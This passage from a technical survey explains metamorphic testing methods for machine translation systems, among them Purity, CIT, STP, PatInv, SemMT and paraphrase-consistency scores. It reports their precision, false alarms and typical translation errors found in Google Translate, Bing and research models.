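| 0 | 194 | 154 (79%) | 226 | 177 (78%) |
| 1 | 130 | 105 (81%) | 142 | 116 (82%) |
| 2 | 58 | 56 (97%) | 64 | 59 (92%) |
| 3 | 23 | 23 (100%) | 32 | 29 (91%) |

The same faulty translation can appear in several pairs. At the lowest threshold, Purity found 123 distinct faulty translations for Google and 142 for Bing.

He and colleagues suggest a threshold of 2 for English to Chinese, which raises precision above 90%. This setting gives up about two thirds of the faulty pairs, including some serious ones. In one, the longer translation left out "chummy" from "chummy bilateral talks". The missing Chinese word has two characters, so the distance is exactly 2 and Purity would not report it. Many Chinese words have two characters, so this setting can easily miss a single omitted word.

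Wrong words were again the most common error. For instance, Bing translated "the General Motors plant" as the General Motors company. Purity also found many cases of wrong logic, which affected 55 of Bing's 142 faulty translations. In one, Bing translated "approval on two separate occasions" as "approve two separate occasions".

A threshold of 0 produced 89 false alarms. Most occurred because a word had two correct translations, such as "parts" in "other parts of the world". Six came from parser errors, such as taking "foreign makers thanks" for a noun phrase in "by foreign makers thanks to lower manufacturing costs". One occurred because the name "Ruth" has two accepted Chinese spellings.

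Given the same sentences, Purity alone found 207 faulty translations, SIT alone found 155, and the researchers' own version of TransRepair alone found 88. All three tools found another 14. This small overlap makes the tools look more different than they are, because each one mostly tests texts that the others never produce, and only translations of the original sentences can appear in all three lists. Purity sent far fewer words for translation than SIT, about 14,000 compared with 86,000.

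He and colleagues also tried using the errors to improve a model. They trained a Transformer on about 20 million sentence pairs, then used Purity to test it on 80 sentences of entertainment news and found 42 faulty translations. They corrected these by hand and trained the model further on the corrections, after which it translated 40 of the 42 correctly. Its BLEU score on a general test set hardly changed. Because the model had just seen the right answers, the experiment shows that developers can fix known mistakes this way, but not that the model will avoid similar ones.

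### CIT adds one optional part

Constituency invariance testing (CIT) starts from a shortened sentence and makes it longer. *Automated Testing for Machine Translation via Constituency Invariance* (Ji, Feng and colleagues, 2021) bases the method on the idea that translations of a simple sentence and of the sentences derived from it should have similar structures.

In CIT, as Xie and colleagues describe it, a compression tool first removes all the adjuncts (optional parts such as "therefore" or "on Monday") from a sentence. CIT then puts one of them back to make a longer sentence. The system being tested translates both sentences, and a parser builds a constituency tree for each translation. CIT reports a violation if any path in the tree for the shortened sentence's translation is missing from the other tree.

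Suppose the shorter translation, into English, is "The committee rejected the plan." One path in its tree runs from the sentence to the verb phrase, to the noun phrase inside it, and to the noun "plan". A longer translation keeps this path if it reads "The committee rejected the plan on Monday", but not if it reads "The committee's rejection of the plan was on Monday", because "the plan" is now in the subject and the verb phrase has no noun phrase directly under it. CIT's rule counts the second version as a violation, although it means the same as the first.

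Ji and colleagues used CIT to test Bing, Google and Youdao, a Chinese translation service, with 600 sentences. CIT found 2,212 errors for Bing, 1,910 for Google and 1,590 for Youdao, with a precision of around 77%. The totals exceed the number of sentences because CIT derives several changed sentences from each one. The researchers sent the errors to the companies, and by the time they submitted their paper, Bing had fixed 32.0% of them, Google 15.4% and Youdao 14.3%. Some of these fixes may have come from routine model updates.

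Like Purity, CIT checks in only one direction. Xie and colleagues show what this can miss with the odd but grammatical sentence "The small assorted sesame is easier to sell in the market." Bing left out "assorted" when translating this sentence, but included it when the sentence began with "Therefore". All the paths in the shorter, faulty translation were also in the longer one, so CIT passed the pair. Purity would also miss the error, because its count would be 0.

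A tester can also add a whole sentence. *The paradox of the compositionality of natural language* (2021) describes a test that joins two sentences with "and", changes a noun in the first, and compares the translations of the second. There is more reason to expect the same translation here than with a phrase, because the second sentence is already complete and the change is outside it. He et al. had suggested a similar test as an extension of Purity, which would keep a full sentence fixed and add an unrelated sentence to it.

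### STP removes optional parts step by step

Syntactic tree pruning (STP) works in the opposite direction from CIT. *Machine Translation Testing via Syntactic Tree Pruning* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2024) bases the method on the observation that translation systems usually do better on simple sentences than on complex ones. If a system translates a word correctly in a simple sentence but wrongly in the longer original, the two translations will conflict.

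The STP paper's main example comes from a film review: "A similarly affecting scene comes a little later in the movie." Google Translate translated "affecting" in the sense of "influencing" instead of "moving". Replacing "comes" with "occurs" or "movie" with "film" left the mistake in place, so CAT did not report it. Replacing "scene" with "moment" produced a translation with the same structure, so SIT did not report it either. When STP removed "similarly", Google Translate translated "affecting" correctly.

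#### The pruning rules

STP has to decide which words a sentence can do without. It treats the subject, the verb and any objects or complement as the core. "Albert Einstein died in Princeton", for example, has the core "Albert Einstein died". STP first splits compound sentences at the conjunction and drops most subordinate clauses. It then goes through the dependency tree and applies one of three rules to each word, depending on its grammatical role:

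- Keep it, if it is a subject, an object or a punctuation mark.
- Remove it, if it is an optional modifier, such as the adjective "affecting".
- Remove it together with the words linked to it, as with "a little later", where "a little" makes no sense without "later".

Zhang and colleagues wrote these rules after studying the trees of 1,000 news sentences. The rules also let STP remove a negation, which reverses the meaning of the sentence. The comparison still works, because all the words in the shorter translation should occur in the longer one.

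Two of the researchers read 200 sentences pruned by STP's rules and judged 191 to be grammatical and reasonable. When a program deleted words at random instead, only three of 200 sentences were valid. Some of STP's failures come from gaps in its rules. For example, STP removes "of the WTO" from "China is not the litmus test of the WTO or the world trade", which leaves "or the world trade" with nothing to attach to.

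STP pairs the original with each pruned sentence, and each pruned sentence with any shorter version made from it. Like Purity, it then counts the words in the shorter translation that are missing from the longer one, and it reports the pair if there are more than *t*.

#### The trial on 1,200 sentences

Zhang and colleagues took 1,000 sentences from CNN, China Daily, the BBC and Reuters, 100 on each of ten subjects, and added the 200 sentences that He and colleagues had used. STP made about 11,400 pruned sentences from them. Google Translate and Bing translated everything into Chinese, and two graduate students from a group of 20, all native Chinese speakers, judged each reported pair.

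With *t* set to 0, STP found 5,073 distinct faulty translations for Google, at 64.5% precision, and 5,100 for Bing, at 65.4%. They came from more than 30,000 reported pairs for each system, or over 25 per original sentence. Each faulty translation appeared in about four reported pairs on average, so a tester can read much less by grouping the reports by translation.

Raising *t* to 6 increased precision to 80.9% for Google and 84.3% for Bing, and reduced the number of reports to 1,558 and 1,355. With *t* at 12, precision was above 90% for both systems, but only 52 pairs remained for Google and 69 for Bing. Zhang and colleagues recommend setting *t* to 0 when there is plenty of time for reading, 12 when there is very little, and 6 as a compromise.

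Most of the faulty translations were of pruned sentences, and only about one in eight (604 for Google and 692 for Bing) were of the original news sentences. These errors in the originals matter most to someone checking whether a particular text has been translated correctly. STP found 73% of them for Google and 75% for Bing, an average recall of 74%.

By these percentages, Google mistranslated about 830 of the 1,200 originals and Bing about 920. These numbers are so high that the students probably counted small mistakes too. High precision is also easier to reach when so many translations contain errors, because any error in a reported pair counts, as it did for SIT.

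Omissions were the most common type of error, at 41% for Google and 44% for Bing. The count is well suited to finding them because it measures how many words are missing from the longer translation. Google left out "to tread right now" when translating a sentence about the "very difficult path for central banks to tread right now", but included it after STP removed "central". CAT found the same error by replacing "path" with "line", so word replacement can also expose omissions. Changing the length has a clearer advantage in cases like "affecting", where the mistake depends on a neighbouring word that a replacement tool may never replace.

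### Ambiguous phrases and synonyms

Taking text out of its context can remove information that the translator needs. One of the two errors that remained after He and colleagues retrained their model was in the phrase "one for Best Director". To translate "one" with confidence, a translator must know whether it refers to an award, a nomination or something else. Zhang and colleagues describe a similar case with STP. "The owner of Carrier" clearly refers to someone who owns a company, but "the owner" on its own has several possible Chinese translations. Before counting such a pair as a system error, the tester should ask whether a human translator who saw only the shorter text could have translated it correctly.

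Synonyms cause more false alarms. In the example from Xie and colleagues, Purity flagged the two Chinese words for "tests". The shorter text was "English tests and Chinese tests for the children", and four words in its translation were missing from the longer text's translation: "tests" twice, "children" and "Chinese". Google had used a correct synonym each time. Xie and colleagues traced 88% of Purity's false alarms on Google to synonyms. In their larger trial, Zhang and colleagues measured Purity's precision on Google at 42%, about half of what its developers had reported.

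A higher threshold removes some of these false alarms, but it also hides short omissions like "chummy". Comparing the meanings of the words would deal with synonyms more directly, but, as Terragni points out, the similarity score then becomes part of the oracle. If the score is wrong, the tester will see an error where there is none or miss a real one.

In languages with case endings, the correct translation of a phrase may change with its grammatical role in the sentence. On its own, "the small black dog" is "der kleine schwarze Hund" in German. In "I saw the small black dog", it becomes "den kleinen schwarzen Hund". Three of the four words differ, so Purity's distance is 3. Even a threshold of 2 would give a false alarm. Reducing the words to their dictionary forms solves this, as it did for French adjectives.

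When given a phrase on its own, a large language model may offer alternatives or explain its choice, and the test then counts every word of the explanation as missing from the longer translation. The prompt should ask for only the translation, and the tester should remove any comments before counting.

### TermMT tests technical terms

Technical terms suit this approach because a term should normally keep the same translation throughout a text. Xu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Terminology Translation in Machine Translation Systems via Metamorphic Testing*, present TermMT, which needs neither a reference translation nor a bilingual dictionary of terms. It uses two relations:

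- Adding a suitable reference to the term in its context should not change how the system translates the term.
- Changing part of a term that consists of several words should change its translation.

The first relation again adds text around a fixed expression. The second requires the translation to change. If "heat sink" becomes "heat source" and the system gives the same Chinese term for both, at least one translation is wrong. But the new term has to mean something different. "Hard disk" and "hard drive" are both *yingpan* in Chinese, so a tester who swaps "disk" for "drive" would get a false alarm.

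Xu and colleagues took English sentences from a bilingual collection and tested Google Translate, Bing and mBART, a multilingual research model:

| System | Translation errors found | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Google Translate | 3,765 | 82.33% |
| Bing | 2,351 | 83.00% |
| mBART | 6,011 | 86.33% |

TermMT's precision is higher than that of Purity, CIT or STP at their most sensitive settings, but its task is narrower. A technical term usually has fewer acceptable translations than an ordinary phrase like "other parts of the world", so when two translations of a term differ, it is more likely that one is wrong.

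## Checking that differences in meaning survive translation

TermMT's second relation also applies to whole sentences. If two English sentences differ in meaning, their translations should differ too. A tester can look for lost meaning in other ways, by translating the output back into the source language or by identifying which sense of an ambiguous word the translation expresses.

### PatInv looks for identical translations

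Gupta, He and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Translation Testing via Pathological Invariance*, turned the whole-sentence relation into a tool called PatInv. The team includes the three researchers behind SIT. Their metamorphic relation is

meaning(*x*) ≠ meaning(*x′*) ⇒ *f*(*x*) ≠ *f*(*x′*).

In one example, a news sentence described the situation at the southern border as "now a near system wide meltdown". PatInv replaced "meltdown" with "development". Google Translate gave both sentences the same Hindi translation, which meant that the situation was now "a nearby system". The translation omitted the noun and gave "near" the wrong meaning, so it was wrong for both sentences.

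PatInv changes a sentence in one of two ways. The first is to replace a word with one that BERT predicts for the gap, as SIT does. PatInv replaces verbs, adverbs and possessive pronouns as well as nouns and adjectives. Because the new word must change the meaning, the tool then filters the results:

- It looks up synonyms in two online dictionaries and discards them, along with words for a type of the same thing, such as "hatchback" for "car". It also discards other forms of the same word, such as "said" for "say".
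- It parses both English sentences and keeps the changed one only if the trees differ in that single word.
- As an optional step, it turns both sentences into vectors and discards the changed one if the two are too similar.

The second way is to delete a noun, verb, prepositional or adverb phrase. PatInv deletes only text longer than six characters, because deleting shorter text often did not change the meaning.

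PatInv reports a pair of sentences if their translations are identical, character for character. This comparison requires no parser for the target language and no similarity threshold.

### What PatInv found in 2020

Gupta and colleagues used the same 200 CNN sentences as the SIT experiment and translated them into Hindi as well as Chinese. They counted a reported pair as genuine if the changed sentence was well formed and differed in meaning from the original. Without the optional filter, word replacement gave these results:

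| System and target language | Pairs reported | Genuine | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Hindi | 131 | 84 | 64% |
| Google, Chinese | 303 | 182 | 60% |
| Bing, Hindi | 27 | 3 | 11% |
| Bing, Chinese | 338 | 183 | 54% |
| **Total** | **799** | **452** | **57%** |

Deleting phrases produced far fewer reports, and 54 of the 92 reported pairs were genuine. An earlier version of PatInv, which Gupta (2020) described in a short paper of the same title, had a precision of 45.3% on Google Translate.

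The first two filters left about 24,000 changed sentences, which two services each translated into two languages. Finding the 452 genuine pairs therefore took about 96,000 translations, or more than 200 per pair. *Towards Effectively Testing Machine Translation Systems from White Box Perspectives* reports the same problem, with only 100 errors from over ten thousand changed sentences. SIT needed about 4,000 sentences in the same trial.

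PatInv found 431 faulty Chinese translations, of which SIT and TransRepair together found only 36. However, as with Purity, the tools mostly tested different sentences.

The optional filter raises precision but leaves fewer reports. At its strictest, it left only 28, all of them genuine. The filter also discards useful tests, because changing one word in a long sentence barely changes the sentence's vector. For example, replacing "show" with "think" in a sentence about accepting praise clearly changed the meaning, but the similarity was still 0.993.

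### Why reports are rare and sometimes wrong

PatInv reports two sentences that differ in meaning but get the same translation. Such a report is strong evidence of a translation error, because the same translation can't be right for both sentences as long as the target language can express the difference. Parser errors and synonyms in the output cause many of the false alarms in other tests, but they can't make two translations identical.

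But few mistakes lead to a perfect match. The system must either drop the replaced word or translate the old and new words identically, and it must also leave the rest of the translation unchanged. *SemMT* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes an error that PatInv would miss. Google Translate lost the "not" when translating a phrase about households "not containing only young people" into Chinese. Removing "not" from the English changed the wording of the Chinese, so the two translations did not match.

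The replacement also has to be one that exposes the error. In 2018, the Norwegian Olympic team received 15,000 eggs in South Korea because Google Translate had added a zero to the team's order for 1,500. PatInv could catch this error if it replaced "1500" with "15000", but BERT might never produce that number.

PatInv also ignores mistakes in the words it leaves unchanged. It scored zero in a later comparison by Xie and colleagues, who blame this limitation for every violation it missed in Google's English-to-Chinese translations.

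Random variation in a large language model's output may make exact matches even rarer, so a tester should turn off random sampling where the provider allows it.

Gupta and colleagues traced their false alarms to five causes. These include problems with the new word, which may be a synonym that the dictionaries missed or may make the sentence ungrammatical, as in "They leaves out". In other cases, the replaced or deleted word carried little meaning. For example, cyber threats "aimed at the heart of democracy" and "posed at the heart of democracy" mean much the same.

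The fifth cause is that the system may restore a missing word. PatInv deleted "months" from "Three months later", and the Chinese translation of "Three later" still meant "three months later". The researchers called this a false alarm, and a human translator might well have done the same as the system. But when "the European Union" was shortened to "the Union" and the system still translated it as "the European Union", they counted it as an error. Anyone using the deletion method should decide beforehand whether restoring an obvious word counts as an error.

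Some false alarms come from the target language. Hindi has the same word for "his" and "her", so "his book" and "her book" are both correctly "uski kitab". German uses "Schildkröte" for both turtles and tortoises. By Gupta and colleagues' definition, these pairs would count as genuine, because the English sentences are well formed and differ in meaning. Before running PatInv, a tester should exclude distinctions that the target language doesn't normally make.

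### Round-trip testing and SemMT

In round-trip testing, the tester translates a sentence into another language and back, for example from English to Chinese to English, then compares the result with the original. Both texts are in the same language, so an English speaker who knows no Chinese can compare them, and so can a program built for English.

The comparison still has to detect small changes that matter. Cao and colleagues found that SBERT, the model FairMT uses to compare meanings, rated two sentences 93% similar when one had "at least" where the other had "at most". Their tool, SemMT, focuses on quantities and logical relations such as negation and inclusion. They found such expressions in 17% of 3.8 million sentences from news, parliamentary debates and the web.

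SemMT converts the original sentence and its round-trip translation into regular expressions, a notation for describing sets of character strings. For example, "A string that contains only 3 or more uppercase letters" became "A string containing only no more than 3 uppercase letters" after translation into Chinese and back. The two regular expressions are `[A-Z]{3,}` and `[A-Z]{0,3}`.

The tool has three ways to compare two regular expressions *r*₁ and *r*₂. SemMT-R compares them as text, where *D* is the number of edits that turn one into the other:

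*S*<sub>R</sub> = 1 − *D*(*r*₁, *r*₂) ÷ (length of the longer expression).

SemMT-D compares *L*(*r*₁) and *L*(*r*₂), the sets of strings that the two expressions describe:

*S*<sub>D</sub> = |*L*(*r*₁) ∩ *L*(*r*₂)| ÷ |*L*(*r*₁) ∪ *L*(*r*₂)|.

SemMT-H is a weighted average, *K* × *S*<sub>R</sub> + (1 − *K*) × *S*<sub>D</sub>, with *K* set to 0.5 in the experiments.

| Original and returned wording | SemMT-R | SemMT-D | SemMT-H |
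|---|---|---|---|
| "3 or more" and "no more than 3" | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| "not containing only" and "containing only" | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.38 |

The second row shows the weakness of comparing text, because `~[Y]` and `[Y]` differ in only one character out of four but have opposite meanings. SemMT-D gives 0 because no string matches both expressions. In the first row, only strings of exactly three letters match both expressions, which is 17,576 out of about 321 million strings of up to six letters. Because an expression can match infinitely many strings, SemMT-D counts strings up to a certain length and raises the limit until the score settles.

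SemMT-D also misses some differences in quantity. When Cao and colleagues wrote "a few" as "3 or more" and "several" as "5 or more", the similarity score was 0.957, because the two sets of strings are infinite and overlap almost entirely. A translation that turned "at least 3" into "at least 5" would therefore pass.

#### How well SemMT worked

In July 2020, Cao and colleagues used Google Translate to translate 500 English sentences into Chinese and back. The sentences described text patterns, such as lines with the string "dog" before a vowel. Two of the researchers checked every sentence and judged that 265 had been mistranslated in one of the two directions. Checking every sentence allowed them to measure recall as well as precision.

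Averaged over all thresholds, SemMT-D had an F1 of 0.63, while the four existing measures it was compared with, including SBERT and BLEU, scored no higher than 0.40. But every measure reached 0.69 or 0.70 at its best threshold, and reporting all 500 sentences would also have scored 0.69, with a precision of 53% and a recall of 100%. SemMT-D's advantage in this trial is that its results depend less on the choice of threshold.

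The advantage is clearer for the errors that SemMT targets. SemMT-D detected 59 of the 60 errors in logic, while the best existing measure detected 37. For omissions, BLEU did better, detecting 32 of 35 while SemMT-D detected 28.

Cao and colleagues also compared SemMT with other tools on 200 sentences, counting only errors in the translation into Chinese. SemMT-R had an F1 of 0.56, SIT 0.49 and TransRepair at most 0.45. PatInv reported only 16 issues, just over half of them real. The sentences came from the dataset that the researchers had used to train their converter, which gave SemMT an advantage.

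Ordinary prose would be harder to check. SemMT reduces the sentence about households to "X not containing only Y" before comparing it, so it could not detect a mistranslation of "northwest" elsewhere in the sentence.

#### Which trip went wrong

Of the 265 errors, 148 involved singular and plural. Chinese nouns usually have the same form for both, so a correct Chinese translation may not show whether the English was "letter" or "letters", and the system may choose the wrong one when translating back into English. Cao and colleagues counted these cases as mistranslations but also discuss them as a source of false alarms. Testers can avoid most of these false alarms by choosing an intermediate language that marks the plural.

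Of the other 117 errors, 87 occurred in the translation into Chinese and 30 in the translation back into English. Someone who needs only English-to-Chinese translation would have no use for those 30 reports.

To locate the faulty trip, the researchers compared Google's translations with those of Bing and Youdao and blamed the trip on which Google's output was more unusual. When they used SBERT for the comparison, they identified the faulty trip in 76% of cases. Always blaming the trip into Chinese would have been right in 74%, so a tester gains little from the extra translations.

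Two faults can also cancel each other out. Suppose a system translates "campus" as the Chinese word for "camp", then translates that word back as "campus". The English sentence comes back unchanged, so the test passes even though the Chinese is wrong. A system that copied the English unchanged in both directions would get a perfect score. Using a different system to translate back makes it less likely that errors will cancel out.

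Translating a sentence back into its original language can miss an error when the original contains an ambiguous word. *Detecting Word Sense Disambiguation Biases in Machine Translation* (Emelin, Titov and Sennrich, 2020) gives the example "John met his wife in the hot spring of 1988." The German translation should use "Frühling", the season, but Google Translate used "Quelle", a source of water. Translating this German sentence correctly back into English gives "hot spring" again.

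### Back-deduction testing of word senses

*Back Deduction Based Testing for Word Sense Disambiguation Ability of Machine Translation* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for finding errors of this kind. It uses the translated word to deduce which sense of the original word the system chose. For example, "Quelle" can translate "spring" only in the sense of a water source, but "of 1988" shows that the season is meant, so the translation is wrong. The deduction itself doesn't require changing the original sentence or translating the output back.

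This check works because languages divide up meanings differently. *One Sense per Translation* (2021) gives the example of the English word "field", which is "champ" in French when it means a grassy field and "domaine" when it means a field of study. In that paper, a method that identifies word senses from translations had a precision of about 93% against manual annotations.

Wang and colleagues tested three translation systems, including Google Translate and Bing, on millions of sentences. They report many word-sense errors, with more than 80% accuracy for each system. They used Google and Bing in March and April 2022, according to their reference list.

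The deduction fails when the target word is ambiguous in the same way. "Operation" and the French "opération" can both mean surgery or a military campaign, so the tester can't tell from the French word which sense the system chose. This matters little, because the French reader has the same context as the English reader. Gaps in the dictionary are a bigger problem, because the tester may get a false alarm if a correct translation is listed under only one of the senses it can express. The tester also needs a reliable way to decide which sense the original sentence calls for, because a mistake there can make a correct translation look wrong.

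## Rewording a sentence without changing its meaning

A paraphrase test is the reverse of PatInv. The tester rewords a sentence without changing its meaning, and expects the new translation to mean the same as the old one and be just as good.

Suppose the original sentence is "She returned the book to me", the changed sentence is "She gave the book back to me", and the target language is German. The tester can require the two translations to be identical, to be equivalent in meaning, or to be of equal quality:

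| German translations | Identical | Equivalent | Equal quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sie gab mir das Buch zurück" both times | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Sie gab mir das Buch zurück" and "Sie hat mir das Buch zurückgegeben" (both correct) | No | Yes | Yes |
| One leaves out "to me", the other turns "book" into "exercise book" | No | No | Perhaps |
| One is correct, the other leaves out "to me" | No | No | No |

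Identical output is the strictest requirement and the easiest to check, because a program only has to compare two strings. Checking whether two translations are equivalent in meaning takes a human reader or a measure of meaning. Equal quality is the loosest requirement, since two translations can meet it even if they contain different errors, as long as the errors are about equally serious.

### Wordings that share one translation

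Requiring identical output is fairest when the target language can't easily express the difference between two wordings. Bremerman, Ren and May (2022) studied differences of this kind in *Machine Translation Robustness to Natural Asemantic Variation*. In Japanese, for example, "she returned the book to me" can have an informal verb ending, a masculine word for "me", or a verb form that presents the return as a favour. English can't concisely convey any of this, so all these versions can have the same English translation.

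Whether a difference is of this kind depends on the language pair. Emphasising the subject of the French sentence "Je vais à la bibliothèque" ("I'm going to the library") barely changes the written English translation, but it would matter in a target language that marks such emphasis.

The variants came from people rather than a program. The language-learning company Duolingo had published English sentences with all the translations it accepts from learners, about 300 per sentence on average. Bremerman and colleagues reversed the direction, using the accepted translations as source sentences and the English sentence as their shared reference. For each of five languages, their test set had 500 English sentences and between 28,000 (Vietnamese) and 170,000 (Japanese) source sentences.

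They found two common kinds of error in M2M-100, a multilingual research model. The first occurred when a sentence left something unsaid. The model correctly translated a Japanese sentence as "This is a type of tomato", but when the subject was omitted, as it often is in Japanese, it produced "Species of tomatoes". The second involved rarer synonyms. The model translated a Portuguese sentence containing "por favor", the usual phrase for "please", as "Please don't wake her up now", but when the rarer "por obséquio" was used instead, it produced "For obsession, don't wake her up now."

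#### The CONSIST score

Bremerman and colleagues measured quality with BLEU and consistency with a new score, CONSIST. To calculate it for one English sentence, they sort the system's outputs into groups of identical translations and rank the groups by size. If there are *n* source wordings and the *j*-th largest group contains *g*<sub>j</sub> outputs, then

CONSIST = (1 ÷ *n*) × Σ<sub>j</sub> (*g*<sub>j</sub> ÷ *j*).

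The largest group counts in full, the second largest counts half, the third a third, and so on. In the paper's example, 1,000 wordings produce three different translations, one of them 750 times, another 200 times and the last 50 times:

(750 ÷ 1 + 200 ÷ 2 + 50 ÷ 3) ÷ 1,000 = 866.67 ÷ 1,000 ≈ 0.867.

Implementations of the score should use counts, as this calculation does. The definition in the main text uses counts and agrees with the example, but the appendix with the example describes *g*<sub>j</sub> as the group's share of the total. Dividing shares by *n* again would give 0.00087. The final score is the average over all the English sentences, on a scale up to 100.

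The lowest possible score occurs when every translation is different, and it falls as the number of wordings grows. It is 0.75 for two wordings, 0.29 for ten, and less than 0.01 for 1,000. Any system will therefore get a high score when tested with only two or three wordings per sentence, and scores are comparable only between sets with the same number of wordings.

CONSIST also does not measure whether translations are correct, so a system that gave the same wrong sentence for every wording would score 1. Any difference between two outputs puts them in separate groups, even if both are correct. For 92 Japanese wordings of "It is a kind of tomato", a baseline model got 52 wrong, with outputs such as "Something about tomatoes". Its correct outputs included "It is a variety of tomato" and "This is a type of tomato", which count as inconsistent with each other. For longer sentences, where exact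 matches are rare, the paper offers a slower alternative, the average BLEU score between pairs of outputs, which gives credit for partial matches.

#### Consistency and quality can diverge

Bremerman and colleagues then trained M2M-100 further on Duolingo sentences, using either ten random wordings of each sentence or all of them:

| Source language | As released: BLEU | As released: CONSIST | Ten wordings: BLEU | Ten wordings: CONSIST | All wordings: BLEU | All wordings: CONSIST |
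|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungarian | 49.3 | 55.8 | 65.9 | 75.7 | 65.5 | 78.8 |
| Japanese | 44.6 | 52.4 | 65.2 | 73.8 | 55.3 | 75.2 |
| Portuguese | 49.5 | 54.7 | 67.3 | 72.3 | 66.7 | 77.6 |

Using all the Japanese wordings instead of ten raised consistency slightly but lowered BLEU by ten points. In Portuguese, using only the most common wording of each sentence had the opposite effect, raising BLEU from 49.5 to 51.2 and lowering CONSIST from 54.7 to 47.3. A tester who reports only one of the two scores could therefore mistake a worse model for a better one.

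Which model does best also depends on how the test sentences are worded. The model trained on the most common wordings did best on test sentences with common wordings, while the model trained on ten random wordings did best on those with the rarest wordings.

### Synonyms, recombined sentences and idioms

In *The paradox of the compositionality of natural language*, Dankers, Bruni and Hupkes examined how far a translation model builds a sentence's translation from the translations of its parts. They trained Transformers to translate English into Dutch on about 1 million, 9 million or 69 million sentence pairs, with five models for each amount of data, and gave them three tests.

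The synonym test used 20 pairs of British and American terms, such as "doughnut" and "donut" or "aubergine" and "eggplant". The two terms in each pair mean the same and have the same Dutch translation, so the test required identical output.

The recombination test changes the meaning of the input, but only outside the part being compared, so it is not strictly a paraphrase test. One version, mentioned earlier, compares translations of the second of two joined sentences after the researchers either changed one noun in the first sentence or replaced that whole sentence. Another version replaced a noun in a single sentence and allowed one word of the translation to change, plus the Dutch article if necessary.

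They ran the tests on three kinds of data. Synthetic sentences came from simple templates, as in "The poet criticises the king." Semi-natural sentences combined a template with a phrase from real text. The template "The friend reads an article about ...", for example, could end with "the development of ascites in rats with liver cirrhosis". Natural sentences came unchanged from a large collection of translated texts. The models trained on the most data were consistent in the following shares of cases:

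| Change and part compared | Synthetic | Semi-natural | Natural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym swapped, whole translation | 76% | 62% | 63% |
| Synonym swapped, translation of the synonym only | 93% | 93% | 85% |
| Noun changed in first sentence, second sentence compared | 92% | 76% | 72% |
| First sentence replaced, second sentence compared | 82% | 49% | 47% |
| Subject noun changed in a single sentence | 84% | 64% | Not tested |

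On natural sentences, replacing a word with a synonym changed the translation in 37% of cases, but changed the translation of the synonym itself in only 15%. Most of the conflicts were therefore elsewhere in the sentence, where a tester who checked only the replaced word would miss them.

The models looked more consistent on synthetic sentences than on natural ones, while results on semi-natural sentences were close to the natural results. A tester can therefore put real phrases into templates and keep some control without making the test much too easy. Models trained on less data were less consistent. When the researchers replaced the first of two natural sentences, the smallest models translated the second sentence the same way in only 25% of cases.

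#### The idiom test

The idiom test uses 20 English idioms that should not be translated word by word. It checks for Dutch words that would reveal a literal translation. For "by heart", the word was "hart" ("heart"), because the Dutch expression is "uit het hoofd", literally "from the head".

The researchers ran this test at ten points during training. At first, the models produced mostly common Dutch words with no clear relation to the idiom. They then translated idioms literally, and later learned the correct expressions. At the worst point, the models trained on the most data translated "out of the blue" literally in 95% of natural sentences, but "come to terms with" in only 11%. When the researchers surrounded each idiom with ten random words, the models translated nearly all the idioms literally. So the models changed a translation because of an unrelated word elsewhere, but also failed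 to use context when an idiom required it.

Idioms remain difficult for newer models. *Evaluating the Impact of Verbal Multiword Expressions on Machine Translation* (Liu, Ghosh and Jiang, 2025) compared translations into four languages of 100 English sentences containing verbal idioms and 100 containing no such expressions. On an automatic quality scale from 0 to 1, the idiom sentences scored 0.11 lower for GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, and 0.13 lower for Google Translate. GPT-5.1 showed no gap on average for phrasal verbs like "give up". One Chinese translation of "He's dead to the world", which means that he is fast asleep, said that he is dead.

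#### How many conflicts were errors

To find out which conflicts were mistakes, Dankers and colleagues read 900 inconsistent pairs from the synonym test and another 900 from the recombination test. In the recombination test, the differences fell into four groups:

- 40% were errors in one of the two translations.
- 38% were rephrasings, such as "arts" and "dokter", which both mean "doctor".
- 16% came from an ambiguity in the English. For example, "director" became "directeur" (of a company) in one translation and "regisseur" (of a film) in the other.
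- 6% were differences in punctuation or other formatting.

The share of errors fell from 59% for the models with the least training data to 27% for those with the most. A test that requires identical output would raise more false alarms on the better models, because more of their differences are just rephrasing.

When a sentence has several correct translations, nothing in the source determines which one a model should choose. The researchers looked for signs that British or American spelling led the models to choose a matching style in Dutch, and found none. These rephrasings do no harm to someone reading a single translation, but they can matter in a manual or contract that needs uniform wording. A small difference in wording can also turn a rephrasing into an error. "The single largest business establishment" could correctly become "de grootste" ("the largest"), but "de enige grootste"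 ("the only largest") would be wrong.

Some errors were obvious. For example, when a sentence about a king eating a doughnut used the spelling "donut", the model sometimes wrote "ezel", which is Dutch for "donkey".

### Comparing the loss in the output with the loss in the input

So far, the changed sentence has meant the same as the original, but many automatic changes alter the meaning slightly, and the translation should then change slightly too. *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (Michel, Li and colleagues, 2019) proposes that a change should count against a system only if the output loses more meaning than the input did.

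Write *r* for a reference translation of the original sentence, and let *s* be a similarity score between 0 and 1. The relative loss in the output is

*L* = [*s*(*r*, *f*(*x*)) − *s*(*r*, *f*(*x′*))] ÷ *s*(*r*, *f*(*x*)),

or 0 if the translation of the changed sentence is at least as close to the reference. The perturbation counts if

*s*(*x*, *x′*) + *L* > 1,

which is the same as *L* > 1 − *s*(*x*, *x′*). The right-hand side is the loss in the input.

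Suppose the changed sentence has a similarity of 0.90 to the original, and the translation's score falls from 0.60 to 0.45. The score has fallen by a fraction of 0.15 ÷ 0.60 = 0.25, while the input has lost only 0.10 in similarity, so the case counts. The sum of the input similarity and the fractional fall in score is 0.90 + 0.25 = 1.15. If the similarity were only 0.70, the sum would be 0.95 and the case would not count.

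Michel and colleagues asked people to rate how similar two sentences were in meaning, from 0 (completely different, or one sentence is meaningless) to 5 (essentially the same, and both sentences are well formed). Of the automatic scores they tested, chrF, which compares short runs of characters, agreed best with the ratings. Its correlation with them was 0.59 for the French inputs and 0.50 for the English outputs, compared with 0.42 and 0.36 for BLEU.

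They used the rule to compare three ways of changing three words in a sentence. In each case, they used information from inside the model to choose changes likely to do damage. The averages for a French-to-English Transformer that processed whole words were as follows:

| Type of change | Similarity of the inputs | Loss in the output | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace with any word | 0.732 | 0.247 | 0.979 |
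| Replace with one of the ten most similar words | 0.779 | 0.186 | 0.965 |
| Swap letters inside the word | 0.870 | 0.218 | 1.088 |

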